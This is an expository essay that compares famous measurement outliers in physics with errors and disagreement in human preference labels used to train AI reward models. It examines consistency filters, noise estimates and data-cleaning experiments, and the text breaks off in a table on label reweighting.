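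In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported an anomaly that turned out to be a mistake. They had timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, over the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 60 nanoseconds sooner, with an estimated uncertainty of only about 10 nanoseconds.

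OPERA's result rested on about 15,000 neutrinos recorded over three years. It contradicted a principle that physicists had tested for a century and fitted badly with observations of the supernova of 1987. Neutrinos from that star, about 168,000 light years away, reached the earth a few hours before its light. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion as OPERA's appeared to, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison was not conclusive, because OPERA's neutrinos had far more energy.

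The OPERA team spent months looking for an error before it published the measurement. It proposed no theory to explain the result and asked other physicists to scrutinise it. The team also repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed any doubt about when each one had left. The twenty neutrinos recorded this way again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

The cause was a loose optical fibre cable that carried the time signal to the detector's clock. The poor connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. After correcting for both, the team found no significant difference between the neutrinos' speed and the speed of light. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, also found that the neutrinos travelled at the expected speed.

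Physicists who had doubted the result were right, but deleting it would still have been a mistake. The cable would have stayed loose, and every later measurement that depended on it would have carried the same error. The investigation caused the team some embarrassment, but it left them with a working clock.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

These four anomalies are not a random sample, so the two discoveries among them don't show how often outliers are discoveries. Discoveries become famous, but a mistake that someone noticed and correctly discarded is rarely recorded outside a laboratory notebook. OPERA's mistake is well known only because for a few months it looked like one of the most important discoveries in physics.

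Suppose laboratories find 10,000 striking outliers, of which 100 are discoveries and the rest are errors. If half the discoveries become well-known stories, but only one error in a thousand does, there will be 50 stories about discoveries and about 10 about errors. Someone who knows only the stories would conclude that five outliers in six are real, when the true share is one in a hundred. If the true share were one in ten, about 98% of the stories would be about discoveries. Most of the stories would be about discoveries in both cases, so they are little help in telling a field where outliers are usually errors from one where they are often real.

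The stories also leave out any discovery that was lost because somebody deleted the evidence and nobody else made it. We know about the ozone case because a second group was measuring the same thing. Famous cases therefore prove that an outlier can be a discovery, which is a good reason not to delete outliers automatically, but they cannot show how often this happens.

A laboratory can estimate what share of its flagged readings are real by investigating a random sample of them. If all 100 readings in a sample turn out to be errors, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its flagged readings are real. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. According to McPeters, the ozone hole first fell below the 180-unit limit in 1983, so an audit of the satellite's flags in 1982 would have been correct for that year but badly misleading for the next.

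### What could tell the cases apart at the time

Repetition rules out an accident that affected one reading, but not a fault that affects all of them. Rayleigh's nitrogen discrepancy became clearer when he repeated his weighings in 1892, and by November 2011 OPERA's neutrino result had held up just as well under repetition. More data from OPERA would only have measured the delay in its cable more precisely.

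Repeating a measurement is more useful under conditions where a real effect and an error should behave differently. Rayleigh did this by increasing the share of nitrogen that came from ammonia. OPERA, which measured over a single distance, could have done something similar with a second detector farther away. Faster-than-light particles would gain a bigger lead the farther they travelled, whereas a loose cable adds the same delay at any distance.

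Clustering helps for the same reason. The low ozone readings were confined to one region and season, and the heavy nitrogen appeared only in samples from air, so in both cases investigators knew where to look next. But a cluster can also point to a fault. The OPERA team compared its clock with a neighbouring detector's, using cosmic-ray particles that passed through both detectors. It found that its own clock had shifted at a particular time in 2008 and stayed shifted until late 2011, which a change in the speed of neutrinos could not have caused.

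An independent instrument is usually the most persuasive check, if it does not share the suspected fault. ICARUS used the same neutrino beam over the same distance, but its timing did not depend on OPERA's loose connection, so its result was strong evidence against OPERA's. The South Pole station was also independent of the satellite, but it had a fault of its own, and its readings misled NASA for several months.

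A traceable cause can show that an anomaly is an error, but only if it accounts for the anomaly's size and direction. Leftover oxygen would have made Rayleigh's nitrogen too heavy, but there was far too little of it to explain the difference. OPERA's faulty oscillator, on its own, would have made the neutrinos look late rather than early. The cable delay matched the anomaly in both size and direction.

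Some of Millikan's explanations would not have passed this test. In December 1911 a long run gave him a charge of 4.98, about 4% above his eventual result, and he noted that this "could not have been an oil drop". It may have been a speck of dust, but the only evidence for that in his note is the value itself. He had better grounds for leaving out a drop from 16 April 1912, which a review of Franklin's book *Selectivity and Discord* describes as among his most consistent measurements. Millikan at first marked it for publication, but then noticed a problem with the thermometer, which was a reason to reject the drop whatever charge it gave.

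## Which human judgements in preference data are errors

A developer who prunes preference data needs reasons for rejecting a judgement that don't depend on which reply the rater chose, just as Millikan could reject a reading because his thermometer was faulty. Such reasons are harder to find here, because no later measurement can show which of two replies a rater should have preferred.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery. Reply A lists the financial risks, and reply B is warm and encouraging. Nine raters prefer A and the tenth prefers B. Like the 14.0 among the ten readings, the tenth label could have any of several causes.

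| What happened | Example | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater preferred A but clicked B | Measurement error |
| Inattention | The rater clicked without reading | Execution error |
| No settled view | The rater read both, had no real preference and might choose A tomorrow | Depends on the target quantity |
| Different question | The developer asked which reply was more accurate, and the rater chose the kinder one | Execution error |
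| Minority judgement | The rater thinks this user needs encouragement | Inherent variability |

A slip is like the clerk's swapped digits, so the remedy is to change the label to A. The developer meant to record a judgement, but an inattentive rater's click doesn't express one. A rater who answers a different question is like Anscombe's investigator who measures something other than height. The minority judgement is like the height of the very tall employee, and it belongs in the data if the model is meant to reflect a population that includes this rater.

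A rater with no settled view fits Anscombe's scheme badly, because the variation is within one person. The rater's label is a valid observation if the developer wants to know how people choose when asked, but it gives almost no information about what people value.

### What repeated labels can separate

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement and split each label into parts:

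*Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

*Y* is the recorded label and *μ* the true one. The other terms are errors. *β* comes from the difficulty of the item, *ρ* from the rater's lasting tendencies, and *σ* from passing circumstances such as tiredness. For example, *ρ* could lead a rater with no medical knowledge to reject a true claim about vitamin D every time, while *σ* could lead a tired rater to reject a true claim about Venus and accept it the next day.

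Chew and colleagues also give a version in which the true label can differ between raters. The tenth rater's lasting preference for encouragement is part of the truth in this version, though it was an error in the first. Their test compares how well the two versions fit a set of labels, but a good fit can't establish that a lasting tendency is legitimate. In the data behind *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. Either habit could come from a defensible reading of the sentences or from a misunderstanding of the instructions.

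To estimate *σ*, the same person has to label the same item at least twice. To estimate *ρ*, several people have to label the same items. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that the usual way of training a reward model assumes one label per pair is enough, so neither kind of repeated label is collected. With one label per pair, a developer can't tell any of the five cases apart.

Comparisons between raters can also mislead when the raters have labelled only some of the same items. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement was associated with one annotator who had left most items unlabelled. That annotator may have judged differently or may have labelled unusual items, and there was not enough data to distinguish between these explanations.

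### Raters who contradict themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain many non-attitudes. They sort labels into four types: genuine preferences; non-attitudes; constructed preferences, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out; and measurement artifacts, which arise when a rater misreads the reply or the task. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and deal with artifacts by fixing the task or screening raters.

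One proposal for telling the types apart is to check whether a rater gives the same answer when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its two replies swapped, and whether the rater's answers to related items are coherent. Swapping the replies is especially useful for preference pairs because it exposes a rater who always clicks the left-hand reply, which repeating the pair unchanged would not. None of these tests catches a rater who always reads "helpful" as "kind", because that rater answers the wrong question consistently.

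A rater who gives a different answer when shown the same comparison again may still have a preference. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a weak preference can be worth training on.

Raters can also fail a consistency check by chance, especially when it uses close to the minimum of 15 to 20 repeated items per rater that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Suppose a developer uses 20 and excludes anyone who gives the same answer on fewer than 14. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run would still be excluded about 9% of the time. With 100 repeats, as in one of their worked examples, the same 70% threshold would exclude that rater less than 1% of the time.

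#### The same reply, scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a public data set in which people scored chatbots' replies on a scale up to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. In about half of the 136, the two replies differed slightly, so the person may have had a reason to prefer one. In 44, the prompt, reply and model were all the same. One rater scored an ordinary response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

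The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. The 57% share of non-attitudes covers only cases they had selected for inconsistency, so it isn't an estimate for PRISM as a whole. The subject matter largely determined the classification. The researchers classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. Careless use of the scale would explain them equally well, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks.

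The researchers used the PluriHarms data set to test how sensitive ratings are to wording. In it, 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

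That is hard to defend as a considered view of the danger. But the average rating also fell, from 80 for the first request to 65 for the second. Raters as a group apparently saw a difference that the researchers did not, perhaps because the second request sounds more like ordinary engineering. Unlike a test that repeats the exact request, a test that rewords it depends on someone's judgement that the meaning has stayed the same.

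#### Asking raters for their reasons

Asking raters to explain their labels may not help a developer recognise careless ones. Wu tested this with 50 people who chose between pairs of AI replies. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and their justifications were as long as those for real choices and took as much time to write.

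The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a considered choice. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants could no longer compare the two replies side by side, and some of their justifications fitted the reply they had actually chosen.

### Whom a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. The consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the inconsistent ones.

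The figure of 18.6% is difficult to reconcile with their detailed results. For each of 150 prompts, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, but only the 17 changes measure the effect of removing the inconsistent raters.

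Some of those reversals would happen under any filter that removed half the panel. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) includes many borderline requests by design, and a slightly different group of raters can easily produce a different majority on these. The natural baseline is the number of verdicts that change when a developer removes half the raters at random.

A more serious problem is how the filter defines inconsistency. It does not use repeated ratings. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, it calculates

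inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for random sets of the rater's scores

A rater who gives different scores to requests on the same theme therefore counts as inconsistent. But Li and colleagues had an AI model write versions of each request ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so these requests often deserve different scores.

Suppose two raters score five requests about self-harm, and the expected variance in the formula is 1,000 for both. The first rater is strict and gives 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, because any request about self-harm seems dangerous. The second gives 10 to a question about how to avoid the risks, 90 to a request for instructions, and 20, 50 and 80 to the requests in between. The strict rater's variance is 12.5 and the second rater's is 1,250, so their inconsistency scores are about 0.01 and 1.25. The filter keeps the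 strict rater and removes the second, even if both would give the same scores a month later. It also raises the average harm score, since the strict rater's mean is 90 and the second rater's is 50.

This could explain at least part of the strong negative correlation, −0.65, that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm score. But another explanation favours their filter. People who click at random will average about 50, so they will look permissive on a request that careful raters score at 65 on average. Removing them would then make the verdict more accurate. Deciding between these explanations would require showing the same raters the same requests again.

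So inconsistency can be evidence of error independent of the verdict, but only if the measure ignores which verdict the rater gave. Asking a rater the same question twice comes close to this, because a change from "harmful" to "harmless" counts the same as the reverse. The PluriHarms filter's inconsistency score depends on how the rater distinguishes between requests, so the filter is not hypothesis-blind in the sense that matters for a study of harm.

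Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency. They take this to mean that a developer can't screen out inconsistent raters in advance. It also means that the filter could remove a point of view while leaving every demographic group in place, so checking the demographics of the remaining raters would not reveal the loss.

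Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter that depends on the verdict even more directly. They want to use the choices that ordinary users make between two replies, some of which will be careless. Their method takes one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assumes that

probability of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + *η*(*μ* − 1/2)

where *μ* is the rate at which people who pay full attention prefer the stronger model, and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If *μ* is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. But a user who reads everything and often prefers the weaker model's shorter replies may also pick the stronger model only 50% of the time. The method gives that user an attentiveness of zero and discards the labels.

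Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that *μ* is the same for every user, and they suggest grouping users when it isn't. Grouping would help if the developer already knew which users have different tastes. Otherwise the method treats distance from the majority as evidence of carelessness, just as the old rejection rules treated distance from the mean as evidence of a gross error.

### What a noise rate of 20 to 40% measures

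Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) state in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used in alignment are noisy. Their range for human raters is 19 to 37%, which they attribute to crowd workers in the MT-bench study. That study is also one of the sources of rankings in the section on researcher degrees of freedom. Their other figures are for AI judges and reward models.

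*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the MT-bench study, used 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, whom it describes as expert-level. It defines agreement as the probability that two randomly selected judges agree on a randomly selected question. *MindTailor* (2026) quotes the study's human agreement rates as about 0.63 with ties and 0.81 without. Subtracting these from 1 gives 37% and 19%, the two ends of Gao and colleagues' range, so their human noise rate appears to be the rate at which two people disagree.

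Disagreement and error are different quantities even when every question has a right answer. If each judge is independently wrong with probability *e*, two judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

probability of disagreement = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

If each question has one correct answer and two annotators err independently at the same rate, disagreement of 19% implies an error rate of about 11%. But if 89% of people sincerely prefer one reply to each question and 11% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will also disagree about 19% of the time without anyone making a mistake. The same disagreement is therefore compatible with any error rate from zero to about 11%.

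#### Flags from an automatic detector

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise with the program Cleanlab. Cleanlab compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the data and flags labels that look wrong given those predictions.

| Data set | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
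| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF is a widely used set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, published by the AI company Anthropic. The detector flagged 39% of its labels, but that share is not an error rate, partly because the detector apparently looked at single replies marked "preferred" or "rejected", without seeing the reply each was compared with. The evidence is that Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, almost exactly twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues report.

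When a good reply loses to a better one, its "rejected" label looks like a mistake to anyone who sees that reply alone. Suppose the quality of replies is spread evenly from 0 to 100, replies are paired at random, and raters always choose the better one. A reply of quality 70 wins 70% of its comparisons, so the best guess for its label is "preferred", which is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all replies, the best guess contradicts 25% of the labels even though every label is correct. The figure is higher if paired replies tend to be similar in quality, as they often are. In the extreme case, the detector can only guess and contradicts half the labels, which is close to the share it flagged in SHP.

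The detector also misses some wrong labels and flags some correct ones. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong labels and flags 30% of correct ones. If 15% of the labels are wrong, it flags 0.9 × 15% + 0.3 × 85%, or 39%, of all labels, and nearly two-thirds of those are correct. To measure a real detector's performance, a developer would need people to re-examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged pairs, as a laboratory can recheck its flagged readings.

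The labels in HH-RLHF are unusually hard to reproduce. Wu cites 63% agreement between the original researchers and their raters, and the 50 participants in the swapping experiment agreed with the published labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This suggests that the two responses in many pairs are about equally good, that raters applied different standards, or that many labels are careless. In any of these cases, a single label in HH-RLHF is weak evidence of what most people would prefer.

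### Labels that answer a different question

The two safety data sets also contain labels that are correct but unsuited to a particular purpose. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted pairs in which the preferred reply was safe and the rejected one was not. They started with 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and kept 10,931 (11.8%) after GPT-4o-mini had classified every reply.

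Kumar and colleagues describe the rest as label noise, but readers can work out from their totals, to within rounding, how the judge classified the replies in each pair.

| Judge's verdict on the two replies | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply safe, rejected reply unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred reply unsafe, rejected reply safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

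The judge's verdict contradicts the label only in the last row, which contains about 1,000 of the 92,840 pairs, or roughly 1%. Almost all the other discarded pairs compare two unsafe replies or two safe ones, so the verdict is no evidence that the rater chose wrongly.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the label marks the safer of two replies, so a rater who picks the milder of two harmful replies has labelled the pair correctly. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful. In one of their examples, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the rater prefers "Sure, what's your question?" to a polite refusal. That choice is at least arguable as a judgement of helpfulness, but it is backwards as an example for a model that should learn to refuse.

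Kumar and colleagues had a good reason to remove most of these pairs, because their training method treats the preferred reply as an example of safe behaviour. But a developer who wants a reward model to rank harmful replies by severity needs the 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which both replies are unsafe. The pairs were unsuitable for one target quantity, and calling them noise could lead the next user to discard data they need.

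The estimates for PKU-SafeRLHF vary for the same reason. Pan and colleagues' detector flagged 1.44% of its labels as out of line with the rest of the data. Kumar and colleagues discarded 84% of its pairs because they were filtering for a purpose the original raters did not have.

### Disagreement as information

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. Supporters of pluralistic alignment want AI models to represent a range of views or adapt to different people, instead of learning one average preference, so they see a minority label as part of what the model should learn. Wu cites earlier research in which more than 30% of examples showed diverging preferences that came from systematic causes rather than random noise.

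In PluriHarms, a recent attempt to measure this, Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Together, the raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data lies between requests, which limits how much any trait can explain.

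Their results on prediction are stronger evidence. AI models predicted harm scores better when the researchers adapted the models to individual raters. Adapting a model to someone who scored at random would not improve its predictions, so some of the differences between people must be stable. These may not all be differences in values, because a rater who uses only the top half of the scale or consistently misreads the instructions is also predictable.

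*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* also reports stable patterns in how annotators differ. Some assign several emotions to one text more readily than others, and they differ in which neighbouring emotions they merge. A data set that omits annotators' identities loses this information, and a filter that keeps only majority labels is designed to remove it.

The reply is that some disagreement is only noise. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes momentary inattention and fatigue from valid differences between people's labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a rater's judgement can change during a session, which recording the rater's identity will not capture. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that pluralistic methods assume each label expresses a preference. A model adapted to the person who scored the same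 greeting 10, 50 and 100 would learn from answers that express no preference.

Both sides can be right about different labels, and asking people again would help show how many of each there are. Suppose 1,000 people compare the two replies about the bakery and 100 choose B. Some weeks later, the developer asks those 100 again, with the replies in the opposite order. If everyone prefers A but slips one time in ten, about 10 will choose B again. If the 100 came from 200 people who clicked at random, about 50 will choose B again, and if they sincerely prefer B, nearly all will.

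People who misunderstood the question will also choose B again, so the developer has to ask those who repeat their choice what they thought they were judging. An "unclear" option would also help. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* treats that answer as an explicit statement that the annotator could not make the judgement, distinct from a missing label. Without the option, a rater with no view must choose A or B, and the developer can't tell that choice from a real preference.

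## What pruning does to the trained model

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still test whether pruning helps by training one model on all the data and another on the pruned data. Yeh and Li did this for thirteen cleaning methods on four public sets of preference pairs. They first trained Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to imitate the preferred replies. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to raise the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, so it needs no separate reward model.

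Several of the methods look for wrong labels. One has GPT-4o score both replies and flags the pair if the rejected reply scores higher. Another flags a pair if most of six public reward models score the rejected reply higher, or all six in a stricter version. Yeh and Li then either removed the flagged pairs or reversed their labels. Other methods ignore the labels and select pairs for properties such as prompt complexity. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers, with higher scores being better.

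| Treatment of the data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
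| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |

Removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the best score on all four data sets. If all thirteen methods were equally good, the same method would come top on all four by chance about once in 2,200 tries. But in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and data set, the model trained on cleaned data scored below the one trained on uncleaned data.

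On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models voted against roughly halved the score, to 3.273, although under the contamination model these pairs should be the most likely errors and the safest to delete. Also removing the pairs that four or five reward models voted against raised the score to 8.478, above that of the uncleaned model. Three different treatments produced scores within 0.1 of one another, at about half the uncleaned score. Two other reward models also scored these three models below the uncleaned one, so the scoring method is probably not the cause. Something may have gone wrong in training, or the unanimously rejected pairs may have been offsetting a harmful effect of the remaining pairs. Repeated runs would help distinguish these explanations.

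### Removing a pair or reversing its label

Yeh and Li tested both treatments with each of five ways of finding suspect pairs. Removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons, which is surprising if wrong labels are the only problem.

Suppose a method flags 100 pairs, of which 70 have the wrong label. Score each correct label used in training as +1 and each wrong one as −1. Keeping the pairs gives −40, deleting them gives 0, and reversing their labels gives +40. If only 30 labels are wrong, keeping the pairs gives +40 and reversing their labels gives −40. Deletion comes second in both cases, so it is a cautious choice for a developer who doesn't know how accurate the flags are, but it should rarely be the best one.

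The success of pruning suggests that many flagged pairs have faults that reversing the label would not fix. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by the majority vote and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product information. The replies were often generic or invented. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so reversing them added errors.

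Kumar and colleagues found that both replies are unsafe in most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In the first stage of Yeh and Li's training, the model learns to imitate the preferred reply. Reversing the label on such a pair therefore only changes which harmful reply the model imitates, while deleting the pair removes both.

### How much to remove

Some methods require the developer to choose what share of the data to remove. One trains eight reward models on the data set and removes the pairs in which the preferred reply outscores the rejected one by the least, or scores below it. Yeh and Li tried four shares.

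| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

They conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but their figures support this only weakly. They tested two methods on four data sets, and the best average score fell in that range in three of the eight cases. In four cases, it came from removing just 10%. On UltraFeedback, the method in the table did more damage the more data it removed.

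On HelpSteer2, removing 10% of the pairs lowered the score by 0.85, and removing another 10% restored it. If cleaning caused these changes, the score would probably vary more smoothly with the amount removed, so much of this may be variation between training runs. If so, differences of a few tenths mean little. The majority vote beat no cleaning by 0.14 on UltraFeedback, which is within that range, and by 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is well above it.

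For their main comparison, Yeh and Li reported each of these methods at its best-performing share, so they chose the threshold after seeing the results. Even if the four shares were equally good, the best of four runs would score about one standard deviation above the average run. The criterion for "best" also varied, since the reported share had the highest rate of wins and ties in seven of the eight cases and the highest average score in the eighth. The majority vote doesn't require choosing a share, so this flexibility can't explain its lead.

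Pruning also shortens training. One of the thirteen methods keeps only the roughly 6,000 most complex prompts, regardless of their labels. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs, this method raised the score from 6.001 to 6.720. In a single pass with 64 pairs per update, the full data set gives about 2,500 updates and the pruned one fewer than 100. The improvement could come from better prompts or from less training. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would show which, but none of the thirteen methods does that.

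### When similar models clean the data and judge the result

A reward model trained on suspect data is a poor tool for finding errors in that data because, as in masking, the errors distort the standard used to detect them. If most raters favoured flattering replies, a reward model trained on their labels would score flattery highly, and many of the pairs it flagged would come from the raters who had not favoured flattery.

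The committee of six avoids this particular circularity because Yeh and Li did not train it on the data it was cleaning. But another reward model scores the trained model. Suppose all these reward models overrate long answers. The committee would then vote against pairs in which a rater chose the shorter reply, the trained model would write longer answers, and its score would rise whether or not people preferred them.

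To test their results, Yeh and Li had two more reward models, OffsetBias and QRM, score the answers. OffsetBias again scored the majority vote highest on all four data sets. QRM scored the model trained on uncleaned data highest on UltraFeedback, and a different cleaning method highest on PKU-SafeRLHF. QRM is a smaller model related to one of the six committee members, so it isn't a fully independent check.

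GPT-4o also both cleaned the data for one method and judged the results, comparing each cleaned model's answers with the uncleaned model's on 200 test prompts. This overlap did not obviously favour its own cleaning. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on the pairs GPT-4o had kept won or tied 49% of the time, against 70.5% for the model cleaned by majority vote.

Counting ties as successes inflates these percentages. If two equally good models tie 30% of the time, each wins or ties 65% of the time. On UltraFeedback, all thirteen methods reached at least 58%, yet ten lowered the average score.

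Yeh and Li also had people compare answers for 50 examples from HH-RLHF, and report that these judgements agreed well with GPT-4o's. This is the most direct evidence that the gains don't only reflect the use of GPT-4o as the judge, though it covers one data set and one cleaning method.

Pruning by majority vote raised Llama3-8B's average score in 30 of 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and four data sets. With four other language models trained by DPO, it helped in all eight cases on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The case for pruning is therefore much stronger for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include harmful conversations, than for the other two data sets.

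If the committee removes the labels of people whose preferences differ from the reward models', an evaluation using another reward model with similar preferences would not detect the loss, even if it showed a consistent gain. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

### A newer model and a smaller gain

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested cleaning on HH-RLHF with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and measured success against human labels. To find suspect pairs, they recorded how probable the model made the rater's choice, first without examples and then after it had seen a labelled pair about a similar request. They repeated this with 15 similar pairs. They flagged a label if these examples raised or lowered its probability by an unusual amount. A sharp drop suggests that the label conflicts with those on similar pairs,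 and a sharp rise usually means that the model found the label very implausible before seeing the examples.

Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 pairs, about 5% of the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each one with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It found the flagged pair at fault in 32% of cases, against 15% for pairs picked at random. The flags were therefore informative, but Gemini did not find about two-thirds of the flagged pairs at fault. Song and colleagues then trained the model on four versions of the data and counted how many of 8,535 held-out pairs it ranked the same way as the rater.

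| Training data | Agreement with held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% |
| Flagged pairs deleted without inspection | 68.79% |
| Confirmed errors reversed, or deleted if both pairs in a comparison were faulty | 68.96% |

The largest gain, half a percentage point, amounts to about 44 of the 8,535 pairs. The results of reversing confirmed errors and deleting them differ by only 17 pairs. Song and colleagues trained each version from scratch once, and used an earlier build of their software for the version with confirmed errors deleted, so it is uncertain how the three cleaned versions rank. They also repeated the last part of training five times for the uncleaned and reversed versions. On test pairs whose labels Gemini had judged the wrong way round, every reversed run beat every uncleaned run.

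Reversal did at least as well as deletion here, unlike in most of Yeh and Li's results. This fits the arithmetic of the 100 flagged pairs, because reversing a label is likely to help once the label has been confirmed wrong but is risky when a method has only flagged it.

The held-out labels contain errors too. Gemini confirmed 191 in the test set, but when Song and colleagues asked two other AI models, all three agreed on only 38. The number of errors found in HH-RLHF evidently depends a good deal on which model checks the labels.

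The gain was small partly because ordinary training had already overridden many of the errors. The 3,873 pairs that Gemini judged faulty make up 2.4% of the training data. After training on the uncleaned data, the model's ranking matched the recorded label on 71% of clean training pairs but only 41% of faulty ones. It had learned from the many consistent pairs to reverse the recorded ranking in most of the faulty pairs, so deleting the faulty pairs changed little.

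### Reducing the weight of doubtful labels

A developer can strengthen this tendency instead of deleting anything. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give every label a weight equal to the estimated probability that it is correct:

*w* = *pη* / [*pη* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *η*)]

Here *p* is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded choice, and *η* is the rater's reliability, the share of that rater's labels that are correct. Training treats the recorded choice as right with weight *w* and the opposite choice as right with weight 1 − *w*. It then updates *η* to the average weight of the rater's labels, and the cycle repeats.

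The effect is easiest to see in how hard one label pushes the model towards the recorded choice. In ordinary DPO, the push is proportional to 1 − *p*. With the weights, it is proportional to *w* − *p*. For a rater with a reliability of 0.9, the figures are:

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Weight | Push in ordinary DPO | Push with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
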